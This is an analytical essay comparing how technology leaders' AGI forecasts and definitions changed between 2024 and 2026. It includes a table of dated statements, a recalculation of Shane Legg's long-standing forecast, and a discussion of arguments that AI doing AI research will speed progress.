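# Silicon Valley's changing views on when AGI will arrive, and the case for practical AI instead

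## What AGI means and what technology leaders promised by early 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, though the people who build AI disagree on the exact threshold. Several of the largest technology companies say they aim to build it, and the term has steered trillions of dollars of investment, as Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). In early 2025, most company leaders spoke of AGI as close. By August of that year, several had dropped the word or called for more attention to practical products. During 2026, many again predicted that AGI would arrive soon, and some of them also asked for a slower pace. Whether any of them changed their minds, and about what, depends on what they had said before and what they meant by it.

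### How the technology works

The systems in question are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers have it repeatedly predict the next word in text from the internet, and they adjust the values each time to make the right word a little more likely. Predicting well takes more than grammar, since a model needs the boiling point of water in some form to finish a sentence about it. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. An agent is a model that takes many steps with software tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to finish a task.

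Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and size while keeping the basic method. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also find cheaper ways to get the same result. A twofold saving would bring the 40% model down to $5 million, and Amodei guessed that such savings cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. Companies then spend what they save on training a better model.

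In 2024 developers also began to scale a new kind of training. They taught models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first well-known such model, o1-preview, that September. The method worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Amodei estimated that raising spending on this stage from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and companies had barely started spending. That probably explains much of the confidence of early 2025.

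Not everyone expected the trend to continue. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, had already pointed out that much of the urgency came from extrapolating one recent trend, in a field where trends had often been short-lived. Most academics seem to have shared this doubt. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really*, reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

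### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud was one of the first people to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He meant systems "that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. His definition did not require consciousness. Gubrud cared whether a machine could take over the work, from running a mine to planning a battle, because a state with a fully automated war industry could arm itself without delay or resistance. He thought this possible within the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

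The AI researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularized the term AGI in the early 2000s. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". According to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), Voss describes what they had in mind as a system that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". Unlike the earlier definition, this one doesn't mention mines or battles, and its standard is a competent person. It doesn't specify who counts as competent, and other researchers have since raised the standard to the human expert at every task.

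In April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported that OpenAI's new charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system could be very bad at some jobs, but it would have to do most economically valuable work better than humans, without needing a person to work alongside it. The charter also called the timeline to AGI uncertain. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a much looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* cites both the charter's definition and a third test, $100 billion in profits, which was reportedly in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main backer.

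Amodei would rather not use the word. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), called AGI an imprecise term with too much science fiction and hype attached, and described what he calls "powerful AI" instead:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- It can do anything on a computer that a person working remotely can do, and with more skill than the most capable humans.
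- It can go off and work for hours, days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as people do.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a far higher standard than Voss's competent human, and is close to what most people call superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

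Writers often conflate AGI and superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats them as the same thing. But Musser explains that how general a system is and how good it is are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Goertzel and the other early researchers saw nothing special about the human level, so they expected machines to keep improving past it.

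### One system, several answers

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. People who have thought about the term for years disagree on whether it has. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes AI passed the threshold long ago. He thinks the ability to use language makes all other tasks possible, so LLMs were general as soon as they had it. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made this argument in a 2023 essay. By that standard, Astra is AGI, and so were the less capable LLMs before it. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says that today's machines do not qualify. He judges a system by how it learns, so a perfect exam score would not satisfy him. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from less reading, and would not need to take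 in the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple query.

Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does what he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He counts this against the model, but under OpenAI's charter it counts partly in the model's favour, since an employer who gets the same work sooner might say that the machine outperforms the employee. Astra would still have to do the work without Goertzel directing it, and the same would have to hold for most paid work. Voss's wording is stricter in another way. Because it includes "reliably" and "any", Astra would be disqualified if it regularly bungled a single kind of ordinary mental task. Much of the dispute would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on what Astra can do.

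### Four things people call a timeline

People also use "timeline" for at least three kinds of statement. A *forecast* gives a date, or preferably a probability by a date, for a stated level of AI, and events can prove it wrong. A *company goal* states an intention. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company was committed to "building full general intelligence", he did not commit to a particular year. A *claim of achievement* is about the present, so anyone who has a definition can check it immediately. The essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig makes such a claim.

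The *label* is the choice of whether to say "AGI" at all. Schacht, on his personal website, quotes Amodei as saying that AGI is a "meaningless buzzword" if it means some discrete thing rather than a smooth climb past human ability. Schacht is amused that Amodei then cites his own essay, which contains one of the best descriptions of an almost discrete point that Schacht has read. Amodei rejected the label but kept the forecast. Other leaders who later stopped saying "AGI" may likewise have changed only their vocabulary, so their dates need checking separately.

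### What the leaders had said by April 2025

The most quoted statement of the period came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in *Reflections* that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). VentureBeat (2025), which dated the post to 5 January, noted that he gave no timeline for this. He also did not claim that OpenAI had already built AGI. The only near-term date in the passage is 2025, when he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. He then said that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Pillay (2025), in TIME, quoted the sentence about AGI with its ending, but Goldman cut it off after "build AGI". The missing words matter because they imply that AGI had one settled traditional meaning, but OpenAI had published at least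 two.

Altman had been more willing to talk about dates a few months earlier. In September 2024 he said superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Two thousand days from then ends in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. OpenAI had made a similar prediction in May 2023, saying that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, according to Lockwood, whose personal website collects AI predictions. Goldman reports that Altman also said in a late 2024 interview for the start-up investor Y Combinator that AGI might come in 2025, by far the earliest date attributed to him.

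Some claims attributed to Altman were weaker in the original or not serious. In February 2025 he wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". Barfield's article quotes this correctly, but the caption above it describes AGI itself as coming into view. Goldman treats Altman's remark that OpenAI had "AGI achieved internally" as a serious claim. It was reportedly a joke, and in *Reflections* he still writes of getting "closer to AGI", which suggests he didn't think OpenAI had achieved it. Microsoft researchers found "sparks" of AGI, which are less than AGI itself, in OpenAI's GPT-4. Goldman dates their paper to 2024, but it appeared in 2023, which fits her own later remark that it came just over two years before GPT-5, released in August 2025.

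Amodei became more confident in his forecast between October 2024 and January 2025. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In a January essay, he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Barfield's March 2025 article for the news agency AFP repeated the 2026 date from the October essay, but left out the caveat and presented the forecast as a prediction about AGI. It did not mention the January forecast.

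Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 to build AGI and, according to Goldman, said it might exist as soon as 2025 or 2026. Goldman also reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told reporters the world was "on the cusp" of AGI. According to Lockwood, Hassabis predicted that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. That range begins at least four years after Musk's dates, though a reader who saw only "on the cusp" would think the two forecasts were similar. Lockwood also reports that the chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu thought AGI was more than ten years away.

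Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and now invests in technology, said in an April 2025 talk that AGI would arrive "within three to five years" (2028 to 2030). It is unclear whether this was his own estimate. That month he also spoke of a "San Francisco Consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) describes this as his name for his own theory that AI would change every aspect of human life within years. But RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, the organiser's summary of his July keynote, attributes the consensus to the people building AI. They expected the world to change in about three years, while Schmidt said about six.

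## How each leader's statements changed, 2024 to 2026

By April 2025, technology leaders had predicted that AGI would arrive anywhere from that year to the mid-2030s. Most of them said something different over the next twenty months, and the press tended to describe each change as a retreat from AGI or a return to it. Those descriptions mix up four separate changes. A leader can revise the forecast by giving a later date. A leader can also leave the forecast alone but stop using the term or change its meaning, say that AGI will come but matter less than people expect, or put other work first.

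Of the people in the table below, only Elon Musk clearly moved his date for human-level AI later. Demis Hassabis moved his several years earlier. Leaders usually say how many years away it is, which makes it hard to see whether their date has moved. For example, "five years away" meant 2029 in 2024 but means 2031 in 2026. The table therefore converts their predictions to calendar years.

| Name | Date | Statement | Kind of change |
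|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | December 2024 | AGI will come sooner than most people think and "matter much less" | Moment matters less |
| | January 2025 | AGI is a "sloppy term" | Word |
| | August 2025 | AGI is "not a super-useful term" | Word |
| | December 2025 | AGI "went whooshing by" | Word; moment matters less |
| | August 2026 | OpenAI will have a system he would call AGI before the end of 2026 | Word taken up again, with a date |
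| | December 2026 | The next models will be the smartest thing humanity knows of | No AGI date |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | 2026 | Text models will "go to AGI"; OpenAI gives up video generation | Priority |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks by 2027 or early 2028 | Starting point |
| | January 2026 | Roughly the same dates | None |
| | September 2026 | AI has started to improve itself, and the industry should slow down | Priority |
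| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | December 2025 | Late 2030 to late 2035 | Starting point |
| | June 2026 | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | Earlier date |
| | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Earlier date |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind) | End of 2009 | Most likely year 2025, average 2028 | Starting point |
| | Late 2025 | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | Word divided in two |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Starting point |
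| | January 2026 | The same by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Later date |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | July 2025 | Superintelligence is in sight | Word replaced by a bigger one |
| | July 2026 | Agents have come along more slowly than he expected | Later date, for agents only |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | February 2025 | Economic growth is the real test, not a declaration of AGI | Word |
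| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | December 2024 | AGI plausible by about 2030 or 2031 | Starting point |
| | February 2026 | AI will do most professional computer work by 2027 | Different test, earlier date |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | March 2024 | Within five years, if AGI means passing human tests | Starting point |

### Altman and OpenAI

Altman was complaining about the term "AGI" well before August 2025. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI had become a "sloppy term", the same month he wrote in a blog post that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build it. So he was largely repeating himself when, as Goldman reports, he told CNBC in August that AGI was "not a super-useful term". She finds his retreat "especially striking given his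 prior position". The blog post supports that view, but the retreat is much less striking given what he had already told Bloomberg.

By then, though, OpenAI had just released GPT-5, and many people who had expected a breakthrough saw incremental improvements. That made Altman's complaint about vague definitions sound like an excuse. But he didn't give a later date for AGI, and he wasn't speaking for the whole industry. According to Goldman, executives at Anthropic and DeepMind were still calling themselves "AGI-pilled", which some insiders use to mean believing AGI is imminent and others use to mean believing only that models will keep improving.

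In December 2025, Altman said on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI "went whooshing by". He suggested that people accept that AI companies had built it at some point without much effect on the world so far, as he had predicted at DealBook. He wanted them to work on defining superintelligence instead.

Eight months later, Altman described AGI as still to come. Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders for TIME in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), a Spanish-language account of those interviews, Altman said that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI. AGI could have passed in 2025 and still be to come in August 2026 only if the word's meaning changed in between.

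Altman's definition of AGI had probably changed. He told TIME that he expected Astra, the family of models OpenAI was then developing, to be the company's first to "invent new things" in a way that matters, an ability he considers especially close to what he means by AGI. The test in OpenAI's charter is instead based on paid work. A model could produce a new mathematical proof and still fail to run a company's payroll for a month. TIME watched a demonstration in which 16 agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, solved the parts and assembled a possible proof. If the proof is correct, it is some evidence of invention, but very little evidence that the models can do most paid work.

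Altman's forecast is also almost impossible for an outsider to check. OpenAI only needs to have the system by the end of the year, even if it hasn't released it publicly, and Altman himself decides whether it counts. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told TIME that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae rightly points out that this is an internal estimate and that no scale exists for measuring such progress. Even with a scale, the figure wouldn't tell us when AGI will arrive, because the last 20% of the work could take longer than the first 80%.

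Statements by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, show the company turning towards products while becoming more confident about AGI. Kantrowitz interviewed him in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, after OpenAI had given up video generation and started work on a "superapp" combining coding, chat and web browsing. Brockman said everything else had to wait because OpenAI didn't have enough computing power even for its top two applications, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for its user. He also said that the old debate about how far text models can go was over: "it is going to go to AGI".

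Brockman said OpenAI changed its priorities because existing tests were no longer adequate for the technology. He argued that to develop it further, OpenAI needed to see how people use it at work and learn from the results, which would make selling a coding assistant part of the research. He thought AGI was more certain than before, although the decision to cut projects and build an office product could look like a retreat from it.

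### Amodei

Amodei's date has hardly moved. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. Kanchwala (2026) takes the remark from another outlet in *'It's Soon'*. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote 2026 or 2027, so the difference reflects how precisely he was speaking rather than a change of mind.

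He returned to Davos in January 2026 and roughly stood by the forecast. This was a stronger commitment than the original, because AI now had only one or two years to catch up if it improved more slowly than he expected, down from two or three in January 2025. Repeating "two to three years" would have sounded consistent but moved the date to 2029.

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to slow down. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". His call to slow down reflects a belief that AGI is near rather than doubt about it. It also makes his forecast harder to judge. If companies do slow down and powerful AI arrives in 2029, his date will have been wrong partly because they took his advice.

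### Hassabis

Hassabis's statements are the hardest to reconcile with a retreat. In December 2025, four months after the August retreat, he told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He was still among the more cautious company heads when others were already leaving the argument over timing. He then shortened his estimate several times within a year.

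Demis Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast during 2026, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). In April he thought AGI was very likely to arrive within five years, and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he predicted three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. By October he expected AGI within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine, in a profile that Mint republished as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

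Some of the change in Hassabis's forecast comes from the passage of time. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, which would have become about four to nine years by the following October. Instead, he said two to three. The early end of his range moved two years earlier, from late 2030 to late 2028, and the late end moved six years earlier, from 2035 to 2029, so the range no longer includes any of the 2030s.

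News outlets disagree about how his estimate changed in between. NDTV's *Superhuman AI Just Years Away, Need Urgent Action Says Google AI Chief* gives his June estimate as three to four years. Tom's Guide reports that in May he suggested 2030 or possibly sooner. Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite longer timelines from Davos and from a February summit in India, and concludes that the exact sequence is disputed. But longer timelines early in the year would be expected if he was shortening his estimate. The reports do conflict over the far end of the June range, where they differ by one year.

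Hassabis's July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, put AGI "a few short years away", which would fit any of his 2026 ranges. He compared AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire, and guessed that its impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. This is nearly the opposite of Altman's claim that the moment will matter less. Hassabis was less sure about the path there. Nairametrics' *DeepMind CEO warns AGI could arrive within few years, urges global safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here".

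He seems to have brought the date forward without loosening his definition of AGI. In the July essay he defined it as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", and in October he again asked for the full range. He has also proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. This is much more demanding than matching a competent office worker. The test would also be awkward to run, since people had written far less by 1911 than today's models read in training, and one later physics text in the data would spoil the result.

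It is less clear why Hassabis changed his mind, because he gives the new range in the profile without explaining it. 澎湃新闻 connects it partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned its first human trial by the end of the year. Investment and drugs not yet tested in people seem like weak evidence of when a machine will have every human mental ability. Tom's Guide points instead to progress with agents, which Hassabis in May called essentially a practice run for AGI. This is a better reason, though a month earlier he had told Y Combinator that AI still lacked continuous learning, good memory and consistent reasoning. His October range leaves two to three years to fix these problems.

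Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He may well believe his dates. But he may use a phrase such as "a few short years" to get attention as well as to report an estimate, so only the numbers are useful for tracking the estimate.

### Legg's forecast of 2009

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has the longest record of any of these people. He described his views at the end of 2009 on his personal blog, in Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. For the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and had added that sceptics would deny it when it happened. Now he tried to be more precise:

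- The single most likely year was still about 2025.
- The average over all the years he considered possible was 2028, because he put enough probability on the 2030s to pull the average up.
- He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg expected supercomputers, which had been getting exponentially faster, to reach about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. Computing power would then stop being the main obstacle, and progress would depend on whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He was encouraged by neuroscience, since the brain appears to use a form of reinforcement learning that computer scientists already understood. The cortex was the hard part, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something good enough to fill its role.

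In the comments, Carl Shulman asked Legg how he could be 90% confident in such a narrow window when others with similar knowledge, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He added that the few people he knew who followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power mostly shared his estimate, but admitted that they were quite likely a biased sample.

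Fortune (2025) reported that Legg "has for decades said that his 'median forecast'" for AGI is 2028. In the blog post, 2028 is the mean, and the two are different when a forecast has a long tail. The median is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. In December 2011 Legg gave enough detail to calculate it. He said that his forecast followed a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve that stretches further into the future than towards the present, again with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Counting from the end of 2011, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16. For a log-normal curve this gives

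σ² = ⅔ × ln(16/13) ≈ 0.14, and median = 13 × e^σ² ≈ 14.9 years,

where σ² describes how widely the curve spreads. Fifteen years from the end of 2011 is the end of 2026. Legg's old forecast therefore implied even odds of AGI by about now, more than a year earlier than the date Fortune gives.

In late 2025 Legg gave a new estimate to Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he put the odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. He defines this as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover everything the human mind can do, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

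At first sight he has simply kept to 2028 for sixteen years. But a forecast should change as time passes, even if nothing else happens. Legg's old curve put about a 43% chance on AGI arriving before the end of 2025. Once those years are over and AGI hasn't come, that probability has to move to the years that remain. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is then

(0.64 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 36%,

where 0.64 is the old curve's probability for everything up to the end of 2028. The new median falls in the middle of 2030. Legg said 50% by 2028, so he had become more optimistic than his old forecast alone would justify. The other possibility is that minimal AGI is an easier target than what he had in mind in 2011, in which case part of the optimism comes from the definition.

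Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI also allows a comparison with Hassabis, whose definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's estimate puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's range in December 2025 was 2030 to 2035, so the two founders' estimates were almost the same. Headlines would have put them years apart because Legg's 2028 date was for minimal AGI. Hassabis has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, still using the more demanding definition.

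### Musk, Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Nvidia

Musk has pushed back his predicted date, but both times he put it one or two years away. In 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. Nothing in the second forecast suggests that missing the first had made him more cautious, and he didn't abandon the term "AGI" or say that AGI would matter less.

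*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published on the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts Musk's 2025 prediction as a miss. By 15 August 2026, the site had judged five of the twelve forecasts it lists. Only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, although Altman had written only that they "may". The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one in five isn't a fair measure of these leaders' general accuracy. Musk's miss is clear without the site's grading because he named both a standard and a year.

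Zuckerberg replaced "AGI" with a more ambitious term, "superintelligence". In early 2024 he was committed to "full general intelligence". In July 2025, within weeks of Altman's CNBC remark, he published an open letter claiming that superintelligence was now in sight. Counting how often leaders said "AGI" that summer would have made this look like a retreat. In July 2026, he said that agents had developed more slowly than he had expected. This is a real delay, and under most economic definitions of AGI, agents would have to do the work. But he was talking about a kind of product and didn't announce a later date for superintelligence.

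Microsoft's leaders had doubts about the term AGI earlier than most. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "benchmark hacking" for a company to declare that it had reached AGI. He preferred to look at whether the world economy was growing at about 10% a year. That test is very hard to meet. It depends on how far the technology has spread through the economy as well as on what it can do, so a model that met every definition of AGI on paper could still fail if businesses were slow to use it.

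In December 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told The Verge that AGI was plausible within five to seven years, though not on the computer chips of the time, and that the uncertainty was too great for categorical claims. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would be able to do most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other professionals who work at a computer. His timeline had probably shortened, but perhaps by less than the change from 2030 to 2027 suggests, because he had also switched from general intelligence to a list of office tasks, which might be easier to achieve.

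Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. At Stanford in March 2024, he said that AI would reach AGI within five years if AGI means passing the tests people take. He was less willing to give a date for other definitions, because engineers need a defined goal before they can say when they will reach it.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, showed the clearest change of priority in the summer of 2025. In April he had spoken of AGI arriving within three to five years, and in August he urged Silicon Valley, in the New York Times, to stop fixating on superhuman AI. His argument was about what companies should work on and doesn't depend on AGI being far away.

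### The position in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 Altman appeared at re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud computing conference. According to Business Standard (2026), he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) quotes a shorter version, "the smartest thing in the universe", without the qualification about what humanity knows. Altman also said that progress had sped up during 2026 and that he expected it to speed up again, and he predicted that by the end of 2027 people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed".

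Altman doesn't mention AGI in either account. This is odd, because he had told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI by a date then less than five weeks away. His prediction is also a bigger claim than AGI under most definitions, since something smarter than everything else humanity knows of would be smarter than people, which makes it superintelligence or close to it. As in 2025, he left out the term while making a prediction at least as ambitious as his earlier ones about AGI.

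Altman made the prediction at a sales event, where he spoke largely about practical uses. He claimed that start-ups were already doing in a weekend or an afternoon what would once have felt like years of work. OpenAI and Amazon announced that they would send engineers to work inside customers' teams, and offered up to $25 million in credits for using OpenAI's cybersecurity models. Altman evidently saw no conflict between promising the smartest thing in the known universe and helping companies with practical work such as patching software.

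In late 2026, some forecasters outside the companies also moved their dates earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes the reaction to a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an AI able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi thinks such a system is somewhat less likely than not in 2027, and worries that other people are overreacting. The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much, although Amodei has asked the industry to slow down.

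## The case that AGI is close and should be built directly

Most of the people who give short dates for AGI rely on the same argument. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has set it out as a formal proof, but their statements fit together in four steps:

1. Models have become steadily more capable as developers added computing power, data and reinforcement learning, and this will probably continue.
2. One general kind of model keeps taking over tasks that used to need separate systems.
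3. Once models can do AI research, they will speed up the work of building better models.
4. General AI research is therefore the quickest route to practical benefits too, such as new medicines.

Amodei also gives a reason for a cautious company to help build powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called its arrival a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He thinks that if it is coming anyway, a company that refuses to build it mostly leaves the job to authoritarian governments.

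### One kind of model for many tasks

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in only four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, bases the company's plans on further scaling, particularly of what he calls "in-context compute", the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. More of it lets the model reason for longer.

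AI's overall progress has been easier to predict than any particular ability. At the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Anthropic said that rapid improvement was predictable but that it was very difficult to know when AI would acquire a given skill. AGI requires many such skills. A developer can be right that next year's model will be better and still have no idea whether it will be able to learn a new job from experience.

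Greg Brockman's claim that text models will "go to AGI" depends on the idea that many abilities come from one source. He told Kantrowitz that a neural network learns the rules that produced its data and can then apply them in new situations. Speech, image generation, science and coding look like different products, but OpenAI can build all of them on its GPT models, so an improvement to the shared model helps every product. OpenAI kept image generation for this reason when it gave up its video product, Sora, which used a different kind of model. Brockman also mentioned a physicist who had been working on a problem for some time and got a solution 12 hours after giving it to an OpenAI model. The result is impressive, but it is a single example chosen by the company's president.

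Brockman allows for an exception in robotics, which he expects to be transformative. OpenAI is continuing its Sora research for use there, so at least one important field may still need a separate kind of model. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and called the choice a bet. Losing that bet would matter far more if AGI includes physical work than if it means only work done at a computer.

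### AI that does AI research

The third step, in which models help to build their successors, matters most to the argument because each improvement would make the next one come sooner. Without it, steady scaling would still give better models every year, but there would be much less reason to expect AGI in 2028 rather than 2035.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki said OpenAI planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The intern would speed up projects that people have chosen, while the autonomous researcher would run its own. Both dates are company goals rather than forecasts. OpenAI is spending heavily to meet them, and Altman said in the same presentation that it had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure.

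In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make the fullest case for the third step. By then Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and they considered it better than people at running an experiment towards a goal someone else had set. Claude still lacked "research taste", the ability to judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. They offer two pieces of evidence that it is acquiring some.

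In the first, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant doing as well as the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which requires much of the research taste, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents also worked far longer than the two researchers, who would have spent 80 hours in total if they worked 40-hour weeks.

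The second, more direct test used 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 was judged to have chosen better 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 64% of the time. But the person had chosen badly in all of these cases. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

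Favaro and Clark argue that AI would speed up research even if it never developed taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that they cite, puts a limit on this. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose that choosing directions takes 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% ten times faster. Research then goes about seven times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only twenty times faster. But if half of a project's time is spent waiting for chips to finish running experiments, research can go at most twice as fast, unless the AI can find ways to run fewer experiments or experiments that need less computing.

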